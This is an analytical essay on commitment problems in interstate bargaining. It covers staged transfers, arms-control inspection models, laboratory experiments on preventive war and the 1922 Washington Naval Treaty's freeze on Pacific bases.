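A state that won't hand over everything at once may agree to do so in stages, each conditional on the other side doing its part. Suppose each of two rivals owns something worth 1 to itself and 1.5 to the other. A full swap would leave each better off by 0.5, but each would do better by taking the other's property and keeping its own. If the swap happens all at once, only a penalty of at least 1 will deter cheating. If the rivals split it into ten matching instalments, a state that takes one and withholds its own saves just 0.1 before the exchange stops, so a penalty of 0.1 is enough.

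A staged exchange still needs some penalty for cheating that remains after the last step. Without one, both sides would withhold their final instalment. Expecting this, neither would have a reason to hand over the one before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first instalment, so the exchange would never begin. The penalty might be the loss of trade, which either side could cut off, or of the chance to make later agreements.

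When one side transfers military capability to the other in instalments, in return for payments, each delivery weakens its threat to punish nonpayment. Suppose the giver can at first impose a loss of 0.5 on a recipient that stops paying, and each of ten deliveries reduces this by 0.04. After the tenth delivery it can still impose a loss of 0.1, just enough to secure a final payment of 0.1. If it had delivered everything at once, it would have had to enforce a payment of 1 by threatening the same loss of 0.1.

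Staging assumes that the recipient's strength grows roughly in step with what the giver delivers. If a weapon is shipped in ten crates but works only once the last one arrives, the first nine leave the military balance unchanged and the tenth shifts it all at once. Changing when the recipient pays doesn't solve this problem. If the recipient pays in advance, the giver can keep the money and withhold the tenth crate, and if it pays afterwards, the giver may no longer be able to make it do so.

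Chadefaux gives a state's first nuclear weapon as an example of such a lump. He points out that lumps also hamper a rising state that wants to give up strength. A concession slightly too small leaves the rival ready to attack, while the next size up may leave the rising state at the rival's mercy. Two lumps can still offset each other if they have similar military value and the states can exchange them simultaneously, but few pairs of capabilities match that closely.

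Transferring capability in small steps also does not limit the total transferred. In Fearon's 1996 model, small concessions preserved the peace, but under some conditions the conceding state kept making them until it had nothing left. A staged settlement therefore still needs something that makes the recipient stop at the agreed total.

### Why a longer future can delay a deal

A patient state has more to lose from cheating, but as Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, it also has more reason to bargain hard over the terms. He used a two-stage model to show how large each effect can be.

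The states can adopt either of two deals. Each prefers a different one, and both bear the costs of having no agreement until one gives way. The chosen deal then gives them shares of a yearly benefit worth 1. A state that cheats gets a per year instead of its share s, until the other side detects the breach and responds. After that, cooperation ends for good and the cheat loses c per year. With a discount rate of r, which is lower for more patient states, and a delay of Δ years between cheating and the response, a state complies if

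rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − s)].

A deal is easier to enforce when cheating is detected quickly and brings little gain, and when a breakdown of cooperation would be harmful. It is hardest to enforce on the state with the smaller share.

Suppose that cheating brings in 10 a year, that both states lose 1 a year without cooperation, and that each deal gives one state 0.9 and the other 0.1. Fearon's formulas then give these results:

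| Discount rate per year | Longest delay in responding at which the worse-off state still complies | Average wait for agreement if neither gives way at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 5% | 2.1 years | 7.3 years |
| 1% | 10.5 years | 36 years |

Patient states wait longer because better terms would benefit them for many years, while another year of deadlock does them little harm by comparison. For the same reason, a treaty expected to bind for decades is worth bargaining over for longer than one that will soon expire.

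The figures for delay are less reliable than those for enforcement. Fearon's model allows only two possible deals, and he notes that when bargainers can offer any compromise and know each other's interests, models usually predict immediate agreement. When they are unsure of each other's interests, bargaining theory makes no clear prediction. Even in Fearon's model, one side may concede at the start.

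In the model, states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect to collapse, so talks that get under way tend to concern deals they think they can enforce. Historians who study only those talks will find governments arguing about terms and may underestimate how common commitment problems are.

Fearon holds the temptation to cheat and the losses from a breakdown fixed, but a capability transfer can change both. With the numbers above, an even split and a 10 percent discount rate, a state complies if the other side would respond to cheating within about 18 months. If a transfer protects the state so well that it would lose only the benefit of the deal in a breakdown, the response would have to come within about six months. Faster detection can make up for part of the damage a transfer does to the giver's enforcement threat, if the giver still has some threat left.

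### Arming in secret

Debs and Monteiro (2014) examined what happens when a state cannot tell whether its rival is arming. In Coe and Vaynman's summary, the rival arms, or the state goes to war to prevent it, only when this uncertainty exists. A state that could see every weapons programme could threaten certain punishment, so its rival would not start one.

A simplified example shows why hidden programmes are dangerous. Suppose that a state spends 0.3 to arm and gains 0.5 at its rival's expense. The rival can prevent that gain by attacking, but each side then loses 0.2. If the rival never attacked, the state would arm, but if the state always armed, the rival would always attack and arming would be pointless. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably, with the state arming 40 percent of the time and the rival attacking 40 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases the rival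 attacks a state that is not arming, and in another 24 percent it fails to stop one that is. If the rival could see whether the state was arming, the state would not arm and the rival would not attack.

Coe and Vaynman object that a state that isn't arming could end the uncertainty by letting inspectors in. Both sides would gain by avoiding arming and war, so uncertainty alone should not prevent a deal. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors can learn too much.

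### Inspection as a capability transfer

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm and another watches it. In each period, the watching state either makes an offer or takes costly action, such as an attack. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest secretly in arms. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement "closed" if the watching state must rely on its own spies and satellites, and "open" if the other state cooperates with monitoring. They show in an online appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

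A closed deal has to be transparent enough to deter a breakout, meaning an advance, secret or open, beyond the agreed limits. In simplified notation, the condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that one period's investment in arms succeeds, τ is the chance that monitoring catches a failed attempt, and k is what the attempt costs. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and S is what the two states save by having a deal. The left side is the largest reward for compliance that the monitoring state can offer and then withdraw, weighted by the chance that it finds out about the cheating. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

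Suppose the prize is worth 10 over all periods and δ = 0.9. Without a deal, the watching state attacks, which is worth 6.3 to it and 3 to its rival, so S is 0.7. With the new weapons the rival could get 8, so G is 5. If an attempt to cheat costs 0.1 and succeeds 10 percent of the time, monitoring must catch cheating just over half the time. If it succeeds 12 percent of the time, monitoring must catch it about two-thirds of the time. A limit of zero on a decisive weapon needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because the first few weapons change the balance more than a few added to a hundred.

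Inspectors can raise the chance of detection, but admitting them also transfers military capability, because what they see may help their government win a war. They might learn where to aim, which units are weak, or whom to recruit for a coup. If they learn too much, their government will do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. In the example, the deal becomes unsafe once inspections raise the inspecting state's value for war from 6.3 to more than about 6.6. An open deal is possible only if some level of inspection catches enough cheating without raising that value past the limit.

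Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing else of military use, even when one state could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. They reason that a deal with perfect monitoring leaves the slow state no worse off than having no deal, since its rival could break out just as fast either way. This doesn't carry over to a settlement that also hands the rival a ridge or a stock of weapons, because a breach would then leave the giver worse off than if it had never signed. Even if inspectors reported the breach at once, the giver would still lack the strength it needs to respond.

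#### Iraq, the interwar navies and the Cold War

Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War are Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, planning to resume them after sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspections. The office that concealed its weapons work also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether a request from inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

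Debs and Monteiro think that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had stopped its weapons programs. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could have watched every possible site, and that the American-led Iraq Survey Group settled the question at modest cost. But that group worked after the invasion, when the regime could no longer turn it away. Its success shows that inspectors with enough access would have answered the question, but it also suggests that they might have needed far more access than the regime would have allowed.

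Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so spies and newspapers could monitor the limits. A civilian aircraft factory could switch quickly to bombers, conscription gave France men it could mobilise at short notice, and British officials regarded any German of military age as a potential soldier. Limits on these forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because its own stocks had run very low. Revealing this to an ally could have done as much damage as revealing it to an enemy, because France relied on a British guarantee against German attack and Britain feared the French would discover how little it was worth.

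The Cold War case shows how better-designed inspections can help. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which moved on trucks and could evade satellites. It later decided it could not accept such inspections itself. In the second round of talks, it proposed inspecting a single production plant, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had exaggerated the danger from inspectors. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

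The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Coe and Vaynman infer that the risk of exposure explains a substantial part of why arms control is so rare. Even Vaynman's count of about 225 agreements since 1713 comes to fewer than one a year. The inference is reasonable but loose, because they chose the cases and a few very expensive rivalries dominate the spending figure. The cases are better evidence that the mechanism works as described than of how often it determines the outcome.

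Coe and Vaynman also suggest giving access to a third party that would report only whether a state had complied. This removes the danger in principle, but both sides must trust the monitor to be competent and discreet. Iraq had good reason to distrust any monitor after the CIA penetrated earlier inspection teams.

### Technologies that are hard to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies make inspection both necessary and dangerous. They consider how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Outsiders need to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, but if the technology is widely used, a close look also reveals secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

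They applied these two tests to 24 weapons technologies, splitting some into periods, which gave 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements, some with inspections | Warships, aircraft: limits that rely on spies or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

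The same plant can produce uranium for power stations and for bombs. But states keep nuclear plants apart from most other military and industrial activity, so an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a state's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal its nuclear technology, but also saw that inspections could assure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

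Anti-satellite weapons belong in the last cell, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". The superpowers held three rounds of talks on them between 1978 and 1989, and all failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections might create an unacceptable risk by disclosing information, because so many military and civilian systems depended on space technology.

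Of the five technologies in the dead zone, only biotechnology is subject to an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five cases, and states may have had other reasons to keep some of these weapons. Vaynman and Volpe exclude components such as microprocessors because they think states have had little to gain from limiting them by treaty. They think most of the excluded technologies would fall in the dead zone too.

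Vaynman and Volpe also disagree with Coe and Vaynman about one of the main arms-control successes of the Cold War. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced limits in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise, because the Soviet Union now kept them in underground silos and launched its space rockets from large, well-known sites. Both changes could have helped. The distinction matters for arms control today because a government can buy better satellites but has little control over whether a rival's weapons come to look less like civilian equipment.

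### When the rival can gain the capability without a deal

All of these remedies assume that the states can control the power shift between them. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, consider new weapons that spread whether or not the states reach an agreement. In their model, one state already has a new technology, and its rival acquires it with probability λ in each period, through research, trade or espionage. The owner's chance of winning a war is p₁ while it alone has the technology and p₂ once both do. A war costs the two states c₁ and c₂ in every later period, and the owner attacks if

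p₁ − c₁ + [δ/(1 − δ)]λ(p₁ − p₂) > 1 + [δ/(1 − δ)]λ(c₁ + c₂).

Suppose the owner's chance of winning a war would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, war would cost each side 0.05 per period, and δ = 0.9. The owner attacks if the rival's chance of success in each period exceeds about 6 percent. If the owner's chance of winning would fall only to 0.7, the threshold is about 17 percent. If the fall is no larger than the combined cost of war, the owner never attacks, even if the rival is certain to succeed.

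The rival's chance of success often grows as its programme advances. The other state may then put off a costly war until success looks near, and it may wait too long. Bas and Coe apply this to the Soviet bomb. American leaders knew about the programme but, on this account, expected it to take much longer, and the Soviet Union tested a weapon in 1949. Bas and Coe contrast this with explanations that stress American unreadiness for war or moral reluctance.

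The rival has reason to hide its progress even when its goal is known, because an owner that could watch every step could wait until the last moment and then attack. In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections can reassure because the inspected state has agreed to stop. If it has not agreed to stop and is close to success, admitting inspectors may provoke the attack it fears.

Bas and Coe also doubt that trading other kinds of strength would help. A concession made before the technology spreads changes the starting balance but leaves the expected shift in place, so the declining state would soon ask for another. For a decisive technology, they argue, the concessions would grow until they threatened the existence of the state making them. Chadefaux is more hopeful because the states in his model can set the odds for the next round directly. His model fits better if the states have another capability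 large enough to offset the new one and can adjust it after the technology spreads. Bas and Coe assume that they have no such capability and that neither state can monitor the other well enough to enforce a ban.

If a rival is likely to gain a capability anyway, the owner loses less by sharing it. Suppose that sole possession gives the owner an advantage worth 1 per period, with a discount factor of δ = 0.9. If the rival could never acquire the capability on its own, the owner would give up an advantage worth 10 by sharing it. If the rival has a 20 percent chance of acquiring it in each period, the advantage is worth only about 3.6, because it would probably not last long. But the rival also gains less from the deal, since it could wait, so the owner cannot expect as much in return.

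## Laboratory and statistical tests

The bargaining models predict that a declining state will settle if the coming power shift is below a certain threshold and fight if it is even slightly above it. Such thresholds are hard to find in historical records, which rarely show what odds of winning a government gave itself at the time, let alone what odds it expected to have ten years later. In a laboratory, researchers can tell both players the odds, change one condition at a time and pay players according to how well they do.

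### A longer future

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) turned Fearon's model of preventive war into a game for 72 students. A computer paired them anonymously. In each pair, player A proposed how to divide a resource worth 1 point, exchangeable for a dollar. If B accepted, each took the agreed share and the pair might go on to another period. If B refused, the two went to "war", in which each lost 0.2 points and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for that period and any that followed. A's chance of winning was 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 from the second period on.

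Half the students played with a 0.3 chance that each period would lead to another, and half with a 0.7 chance. This continuation probability works like a discount factor, since a low one makes future periods count for less. When it is 0.7, B can expect 2.13 points from fighting at once. Accepting even the whole resource in the first period would bring only 1.56, because A will take most of it later, so B should refuse every offer. When it is 0.3, fighting is worth 0.8 points and B should accept any first offer of 0.73 or more, so A should offer 0.73 and neither player should fight.

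Each student met the 11 others in the session twice. In the second set of matches, when the players had some experience, B refused 63 percent of first offers under the high continuation probability and 51 percent under the low one. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the rates are far from 100 percent and zero. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8 percent of the time.

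Some of the fighting in the low-probability group did not result from a commitment problem. A's offers in those matches averaged 0.63, which was less than B could expect from fighting, so B had good reason to refuse a typical offer. Comparing only offers of 0.7 or more removes most of this effect. B refused 61 percent of these offers under the high probability and 35 percent under the low one, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The model predicts that B would refuse such offers under the high probability, but B accepted 39 percent of them.

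Tingley thinks the players were still learning. In the first set of matches, the two groups had refused offers almost equally often, counting offers of all sizes. B has to look well ahead to see why fighting is worthwhile under the high probability, because with these numbers B would have no reason to fight in a game of exactly two periods. Tingley also ran the high-probability version with students on a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were about 9 percent more likely to refuse, but the margin of error is wide enough that the lecture may have made no difference.

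Most experiments on repeated play have used the Prisoner's Dilemma, where people tend to cooperate more when they are likelier to meet again. Tingley's students fought more when their match was likelier to continue, which is a useful correction, but the experiment does not isolate the commitment problem. War destroys 0.4 points however long the match lasts, while the resource is worth 1.4 points in total in an average match with a low probability of continuing and 3.3 in an average match with a high one. War therefore destroys 28 percent of the total in one group and 12 percent in the other, and the students may have fought more simply because war destroyed a smaller share. Powell made the same objection to the one-time war losses in Fearon's theory. The model predicts no fighting if the odds of winning never change, but this does not rule out the simpler explanation, because the students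 fought half the time when the model predicted peace. A group with constant odds would have shown whether fighting increased even without a commitment problem.

### Making the promise binding

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested the commitment problem more directly. In the three main versions of their game, 230 students in Nanjing played 20 rounds each, with a new partner every time. Each round had two stages. In each stage, the rising player offered the declining player a share of ten tokens, and the declining player could accept or fight. A fight cost each player five tokens and decided who got all 20 tokens in the round, including any already divided.

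In the basic version, the declining player's chance of winning fell from 80 percent in the first stage to 30 percent in the second. Fighting at once was worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens. The rising player could credibly offer at most the ten tokens in the first stage, because it would have no reason to give up any more in the second. A second version reduced the power shift by starting the declining player at 70 percent. The third kept the original odds, but the rising player had to announce both offers at the start and the computer enforced them.

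| Version | Value of fighting at once | Most the rising player can credibly offer | Predicted rate of fighting in the first stage | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift | 11 | 10 | 100% | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift | 9 | 10 | 0% | 41.0% |
| Large shift, binding offers | 11 | 20 | 0% | 44.3% |

Reducing the shift made fighting less common by about 16 percentage points, and enforcing the promise did so by about 12. Both effects are small compared with the predicted change from certain war to certain peace. Part of the reason may be that little money was at stake. Fighting was a gamble that paid either 15 tokens or minus five, and was worth 11 on average. Someone who accepted ten tokens instead gave up an average of one token, or about three US cents, so a cautious person might well accept to avoid the risk.

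The comparison between the first two versions has another weakness. Abbink and colleagues made the shift smaller by making the declining player weaker at the start, and a player who ignored the second stage might still be more willing to fight with an 80 percent chance of winning than with a 70 percent chance. The version with binding offers avoids this problem because it keeps the odds of the basic game and changes only the enforcement. It is the best evidence here that the inability to make a binding promise causes some of the fighting.

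The experiment also shows that much fighting can remain even when the enforcement problem is solved. The declining player fought 31.8 percent of the time when the rising player's two offers totaled at least 11 tokens, enough to match the value of a fight, and 59.8 percent of the time when they totaled less. Rising players offered too little in 42.2 percent of cases, even though they could have secured peace and still come out well ahead. A perfectly enforced treaty can therefore fail because one side is too greedy or misjudges what the other will accept.

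In the basic game, too, the rising player announced a plan for the second stage but could abandon it. These announcements had no measurable effect on whether the declining player fought. Declining players were right to ignore them, since those who accepted the first offer and reached the second stage were then offered an average of only 0.47 tokens out of ten.

Abbink and colleagues found less fighting in two other versions of the game, one in which partners could exchange messages for two minutes before each round and one in which players kept the same partner and role throughout. The second result looks like the opposite of Tingley's, which may be because the two games repeat in different ways. In Tingley's game, the balance of power changes once and stays changed. In the Nanjing game, it returns to its starting point every round, so a declining player who has been cheated is strong again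 a few minutes later and can retaliate. A state that has handed over a ridge or a weapons design doesn't get that second chance. Its position is closer to that of Tingley's player B, so there is little reason to expect repeated dealings to protect it in the same way.

The cost of war made more difference. When Abbink and colleagues raised it from five tokens to nine, fighting was worth only seven tokens to the declining player, and first-stage wars almost disappeared as long as the rising player offered everything it could in that stage. Cutting the cost to one token made fighting more common. Abbink and colleagues find the high-cost result encouraging for states with nuclear weapons. But it depends on the rising player's first offer, and few governments would hand over everything currently in dispute to reassure a rival they expect to overtake.

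### Promises that people keep without enforcement

Some people keep their word in these games when it is against their interest. In *Commitment problems in conflict resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) let pairs of players settle a dispute by tossing a coin. The result was not binding, and a player who rejected it could start a costly contest for the prize. Powell's argument about drawing lots implies that the loser has no reason to hand over the prize, so the toss should be useless. Yet players often honoured the result.

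An earlier experiment by Kimbrough and Sheremeta, which Abbink and colleagues describe, points the other way. One player could pay the other to avoid a conflict, but the payments reduced conflict only when they bound the recipient to keep the peace. People may feel more obliged to accept a fair coin toss than to honour a payment, but the two games differ in too many ways to be sure.

In both, the settlement left the players as strong as before. A player who rejected the coin toss faced an opponent who could still fight back on the same terms, so even a selfish player had a reason to accept it. That reason weakens when the settlement disarms one side. The rising players in Nanjing faced a much weaker opponent in the second stage and kept nearly everything.

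### When fighting changes the balance

Fighting can also look attractive because victory would make the winner safe for years. McBride and Skaperdas studied this in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (2014) with 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The two players in a match were equally strong and neither was in decline. In each period they competed for 100 points, and each spent 30 on "arming". If both chose to settle, they split the prize and each kept 20 points after arming. If either chose to fight, 30 points of the prize were destroyed and a randomly chosen winner took the rest. In any later periods the winner collected the full 100 points without arming, and the loser got nothing.

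The continuation probability was 0, 0.5 or 0.75:

| Continuation probability | Expected points from settling | Expected points from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Few pairs settled once the game was likely to continue, because either player could prevent a settlement by choosing to fight. The results are closer to the theory than those of the other experiments, and the players had more at stake. When the probability of continuing was 0.75, a pair that settled gave up an average of 75 points each, or nearly two dollars in most sessions. But players still chose to settle a third of the time at that probability, and they chose to fight over a quarter of the time when the match was certain to end after one period.

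Players chose to fight almost equally often in the last two rows, although the reward for fighting rose a great deal. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some players disliked risk, which would matter most at 0.5, where fighting has only a small advantage. In the one session where students faced the three probabilities only in rising order, the rate of fighting rose from 51 to 73 percent between 0.5 and 0.75. In the other sessions it stayed flat or fell slightly, so the order may have affected how well the students understood the game.

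This experiment says little about broken promises, because a settlement in the first period bound both players for the rest of the match. It is more useful for showing what an arms race does to the case for peace. With these numbers, fighting pays if the continuation probability is above

p* = 30/(60 + 30) = 1/3,

where 30 is what a fight destroys and 60 is the two players' combined spending on arms each period. If a treaty halved that spending, the threshold would rise to 1/2, and if it cut spending to five points each, the threshold would rise to 3/4. Arms control would then remove the reason for fighting. McBride and Skaperdas assume that rivals cannot make long-term contracts of this kind, however, which returns the problem to the one that Coe and Vaynman studied, of whether each side can check what the other is building.

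### From the games to a treaty negotiation

None of these experiments tests a settlement whose own terms shift power. In Tingley's game and the Nanjing game, the rising player gains the same amount of power whatever the two players agree, so the shift comes from outside the bargain. In McBride and Skaperdas's game, the shift comes from fighting. If Powell is right that outside and negotiated shifts create the same incentives, the first two experiments are still relevant, but only indirectly.

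A direct test would let the first division set the odds for the second. The players would then decide how much strength to hand over, and an experimenter could see whether they prefer several small transfers to one large one, as Fearon's model predicts. The game could also include the trades of military strength that Chadefaux proposed, a remedy Tingley listed among the ideas worth testing in the laboratory.

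In the games, a player who rejects an offer must also fight, while a government can reject a draft treaty without going to war. The rates of fighting in the laboratory therefore do not show how often arms talks lead to war. At most, they indicate roughly how often the weaker party's distrust would prevent a deal that could have benefited both sides. The estimate is rough because a government usually loses much less by refusing to sign than by going to war.

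Students playing for a few dollars may also behave differently from ministers. In the models only the relative size of the payoffs matters, so multiplying every sum by a million should change nothing. In practice, someone responsible for a country's survival might be slower to trust a rival, or slower to risk a war. These two tendencies would push the results in opposite directions, and the experiments cannot show which is stronger. The effect of experience is easier to judge, because Tingley's players moved towards the predicted behaviour as they learned the game. Professional negotiators might therefore come closer to it than beginners do.

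*Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (2017) reports two laboratory experiments that combined bargaining with a physiological measure of emotional arousal. As the theory predicts, participants rejected offers when they expected the other side to become more powerful, but arousal interfered with their strategic thinking. A frightened negotiator might therefore be more likely to miss the danger of a rival's growing power.

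### Comparing wars between states

Statistical studies can examine real governments with real stakes, but without an experimenter's control. In a well-known count cited by Abbink and colleagues, Allison found that 12 of 16 modern cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one ended in war. Power shifted in these cases for reasons outside any settlement, mostly economic and military growth, so the count does not test whether concessions are dangerous.

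It also does not show that a commitment problem caused the wars. Private information could have caused some of them, since others easily misjudge the strength of a fast-growing country. There are so few cases that historians could change the result by reclassifying three or four. A list of rising powers that challenged a ruling one also leaves out those that grew without much of a challenge. If there were 16 of these and all rose peacefully, including them would lower the share ending in war from 75 percent to 37.5 percent.

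Larger datasets of pairs of countries avoid some of these faults, but researchers using them have trouble measuring how strong a declining state expects its rival to become. They can count the tanks the rival later built, but a successful preventive war stops it from building them. The data would then show the rival's forces shrinking in the case where its neighbour had most feared their growth. Forecasts made before the war would be a better measure, but they are harder to find, and governments have reasons to exaggerate them.

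How much leaders care about the future is harder still to observe. Bearce, Floros and McKibben tried to estimate it in 2009 by assuming that two governments expect a longer future together if they belong to many of the same international organisations, their economies are growing quickly and no election is close. Tingley welcomes the attempt but doubts that these facts measure only how long a future governments expect. Two countries that share many organisations may also trade more and know more about each other's armies, and either could make them less likely to fight. If such pairs were found to bargain more, researchers could not tell whether the cause was the longer expected future, the trade or the military knowledge.

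This difficulty is one reason the experiments are useful despite their small stakes. In the Nanjing game, the screen displays the odds before and after the shift.

### The settlements that nobody signs

Even if researchers could measure every capability transfer accurately, studying only the agreements that contain one would give a misleading answer. Governments refuse the transfers that look most dangerous to them, so those transfers never enter the data.

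Comparing only signed agreements can make capability transfers look harmless when they are not. In a hypothetical set of 100 proposed settlements that include a transfer, the recipient would use its new strength to break the terms in 40. The givers recognise 30 of these in advance and refuse to sign, so 10 of the 70 signed agreements fail, or 14 percent. In another 100 proposals without a transfer, 15 would fail for reasons that nobody could have foreseen. The states sign all of them, so 15 percent fail. The failure rates of the signed agreements are nearly equal, although a proposal with a transfer is almost three times as likely to be unsafe.

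The result also depends on how well the givers recognise dangerous proposals. If they had recognised only 20 of the 40, the failure rate among signed agreements with a transfer would have been 25 percent. Transfers therefore look safer in the record when governments are careful, even if the danger is the same. A low failure rate does not justify negotiators being less careful.

In the Nanjing experiment, Abbink and colleagues recorded refusals as well as bargains. In the first stage, declining players fought much more often when the coming shift was large. But among the pairs that got past that stage, the declining player later fought in 11.0 percent of cases with the large shift and 12.3 percent with the smaller one. Someone who saw only the accepted bargains would think that the size of the shift hardly mattered.

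The outbreak of war is also a poor measure of whether a settlement has failed, because a weakened state will often give way when the terms are broken. In Nanjing, most of the declining players who reached the second stage accepted almost nothing from the second ten tokens, because fighting for more would have left them worse off. In a dataset that recorded only whether fighting broke out, each of these rounds would appear as a success. A better measure for arms agreements would be whether the recipient kept to the limits and the giver received what it had been promised.

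Governments also adjust the terms before they sign, for example by shrinking a transfer, spreading it over several years or insisting on inspectors. They are most likely to do this when they trust the other side least. Agreements with many safeguards may therefore fail as often as agreements with none, because they began as harder cases, and a simple comparison would make the safeguards look useless. The comparison could also overstate the safeguards' effect if only rivals that already get on well are willing to accept inspectors.

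A list of signed agreements, like Vaynman's, leaves out the proposals that governments discussed and rejected. Adding those proposals, with the reasons for rejecting them, would help, but the records are patchy and often secret. They would include some safe proposals that a government turned down because it could not tell them from dangerous ones. The commitment problem does harm in arms control mainly by preventing these safe agreements, which a count of broken treaties does not include.

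Researchers could also look for transfers whose size depended on something other than trust, such as a sudden change in the price of oil that made sanctions relief worth far more than either side had expected. Comparing these with similar agreements that had no such windfall would give better evidence of the effect of the transfer itself. This is simpler in a laboratory, where an experimenter could randomly impose settlements of different sizes on pairs of players, including settlements they would have refused, and then see which ones the stronger player honored.

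## Historical settlements that moved territory, bases or weapons

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Munich Agreement of 1938 and Ukraine's nuclear disarmament of 1994, one side gave up bases, land or weapons, and the other later abandoned or broke the terms. Treaty texts and negotiating records can show what each side agreed to and how the giver could have responded to a breach. They can also help us judge whether the recipient broke the terms because the deal had strengthened it or for some other reason, though historical cases lack an experiment's controls.

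### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

On 6 February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington limiting their capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that then dominated naval warfare. The text, in the Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan's limit was therefore 60 percent of the American or British limit. With a few exceptions, none of the five could begin building a new capital ship for ten years.

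No ships changed hands under the treaty, which barred its members from selling or giving warships to foreign navies and required them to disable their surplus ships within six months and scrap them within eighteen. The concession that most improved Japan's position was Article XIX, in which the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to leave the fortifications and naval bases on many of their Pacific islands as they were. They could replace worn-out guns but could not build new bases, enlarge repair yards or strengthen coastal defences.

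The freeze covered the American territories of the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians, but not Hawaii. It also covered British Hong Kong, but not Singapore, which lay west of the boundary. Japan could not fortify Formosa (now Taiwan) or several smaller island groups, but its home islands were unaffected. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan accepted a smaller fleet in return for the American and British pledge not to build up their island bases. This is close to the trades of military strength that Chadefaux describes.

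#### Whether the freeze weakened enforcement

A battle fleet needed fuel, dry docks and repair yards within reach, and Manila is about 8,500 kilometres from Hawaii. If, for illustration, fighting that far from its main bases had reduced the American fleet's strength by 40 percent, its 525,000 tons would have been equivalent to 315,000, which was Japan's limit. The United States also had an Atlantic coast to defend. The military history blog Weapons and Warfare concludes that Article XIX made Japan the dominant military power in the region and left Hong Kong exposed. The freeze therefore weakened one enforcement threat by making a war in the western Pacific harder for the United States and Britain to win.

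But the United States could also respond to a breach by building ships, and the treaty left its shipyards and steelworks intact. The encyclopaedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* quotes a Japanese supporter of the limits who believed Japan could not win a naval race with America and called the agreement "a treaty to restrict the other parties". As long as Japanese leaders thought this way, they had a good reason to keep to the limits, whatever happened to the bases in Guam and the Philippines.

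The treaty specified no penalty for a breach. A government that thought its security had changed could ask for a conference, but the others had to agree to any amendment. Any member could end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice, effective at the end of 1936 at the earliest. A battleship took more than two years to build, but the state that gave notice needed just as long to build its own, so the others had reasonable time to respond by building ships. The notice period was less helpful for bases, because the United States would have had to start almost from nothing on islands much closer to Japan than to California.

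#### Japan's withdrawal

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) extended the pause in building capital ships to the end of 1936. Japan left the Washington Treaty through its withdrawal procedure rather than secretly building battleships in breach of it. It gave notice in December 1934 and began its next battleship in 1937, after the treaty had lapsed.

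The freeze explains little of Japan's wish to leave. It was one of the parts of the treaty Japan had most reason to value, and Japan's withdrawal freed the United States to fortify Guam and the Philippines. The date of Japan's notice is little evidence for or against this, because the notice ended the treaty on the first day the text allowed.

A change in Japanese politics better explains Japan's withdrawal. The army had seized Manchuria in 1931, and the naval officers who had called the London treaty treason had gained influence. These officers wanted equality with the American and British fleets, which neither government would grant. Article XIX's freeze on Pacific bases may have made leaving safer, since the United States still had no major fleet base west of Hawaii. But the article may not have been the main reason that base was missing. In 1939, when the treaty no longer applied, the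 House of Representatives refused to pay for improvements to the harbour at Guam, and Congress might not have paid for large Pacific bases in the 1920s either.

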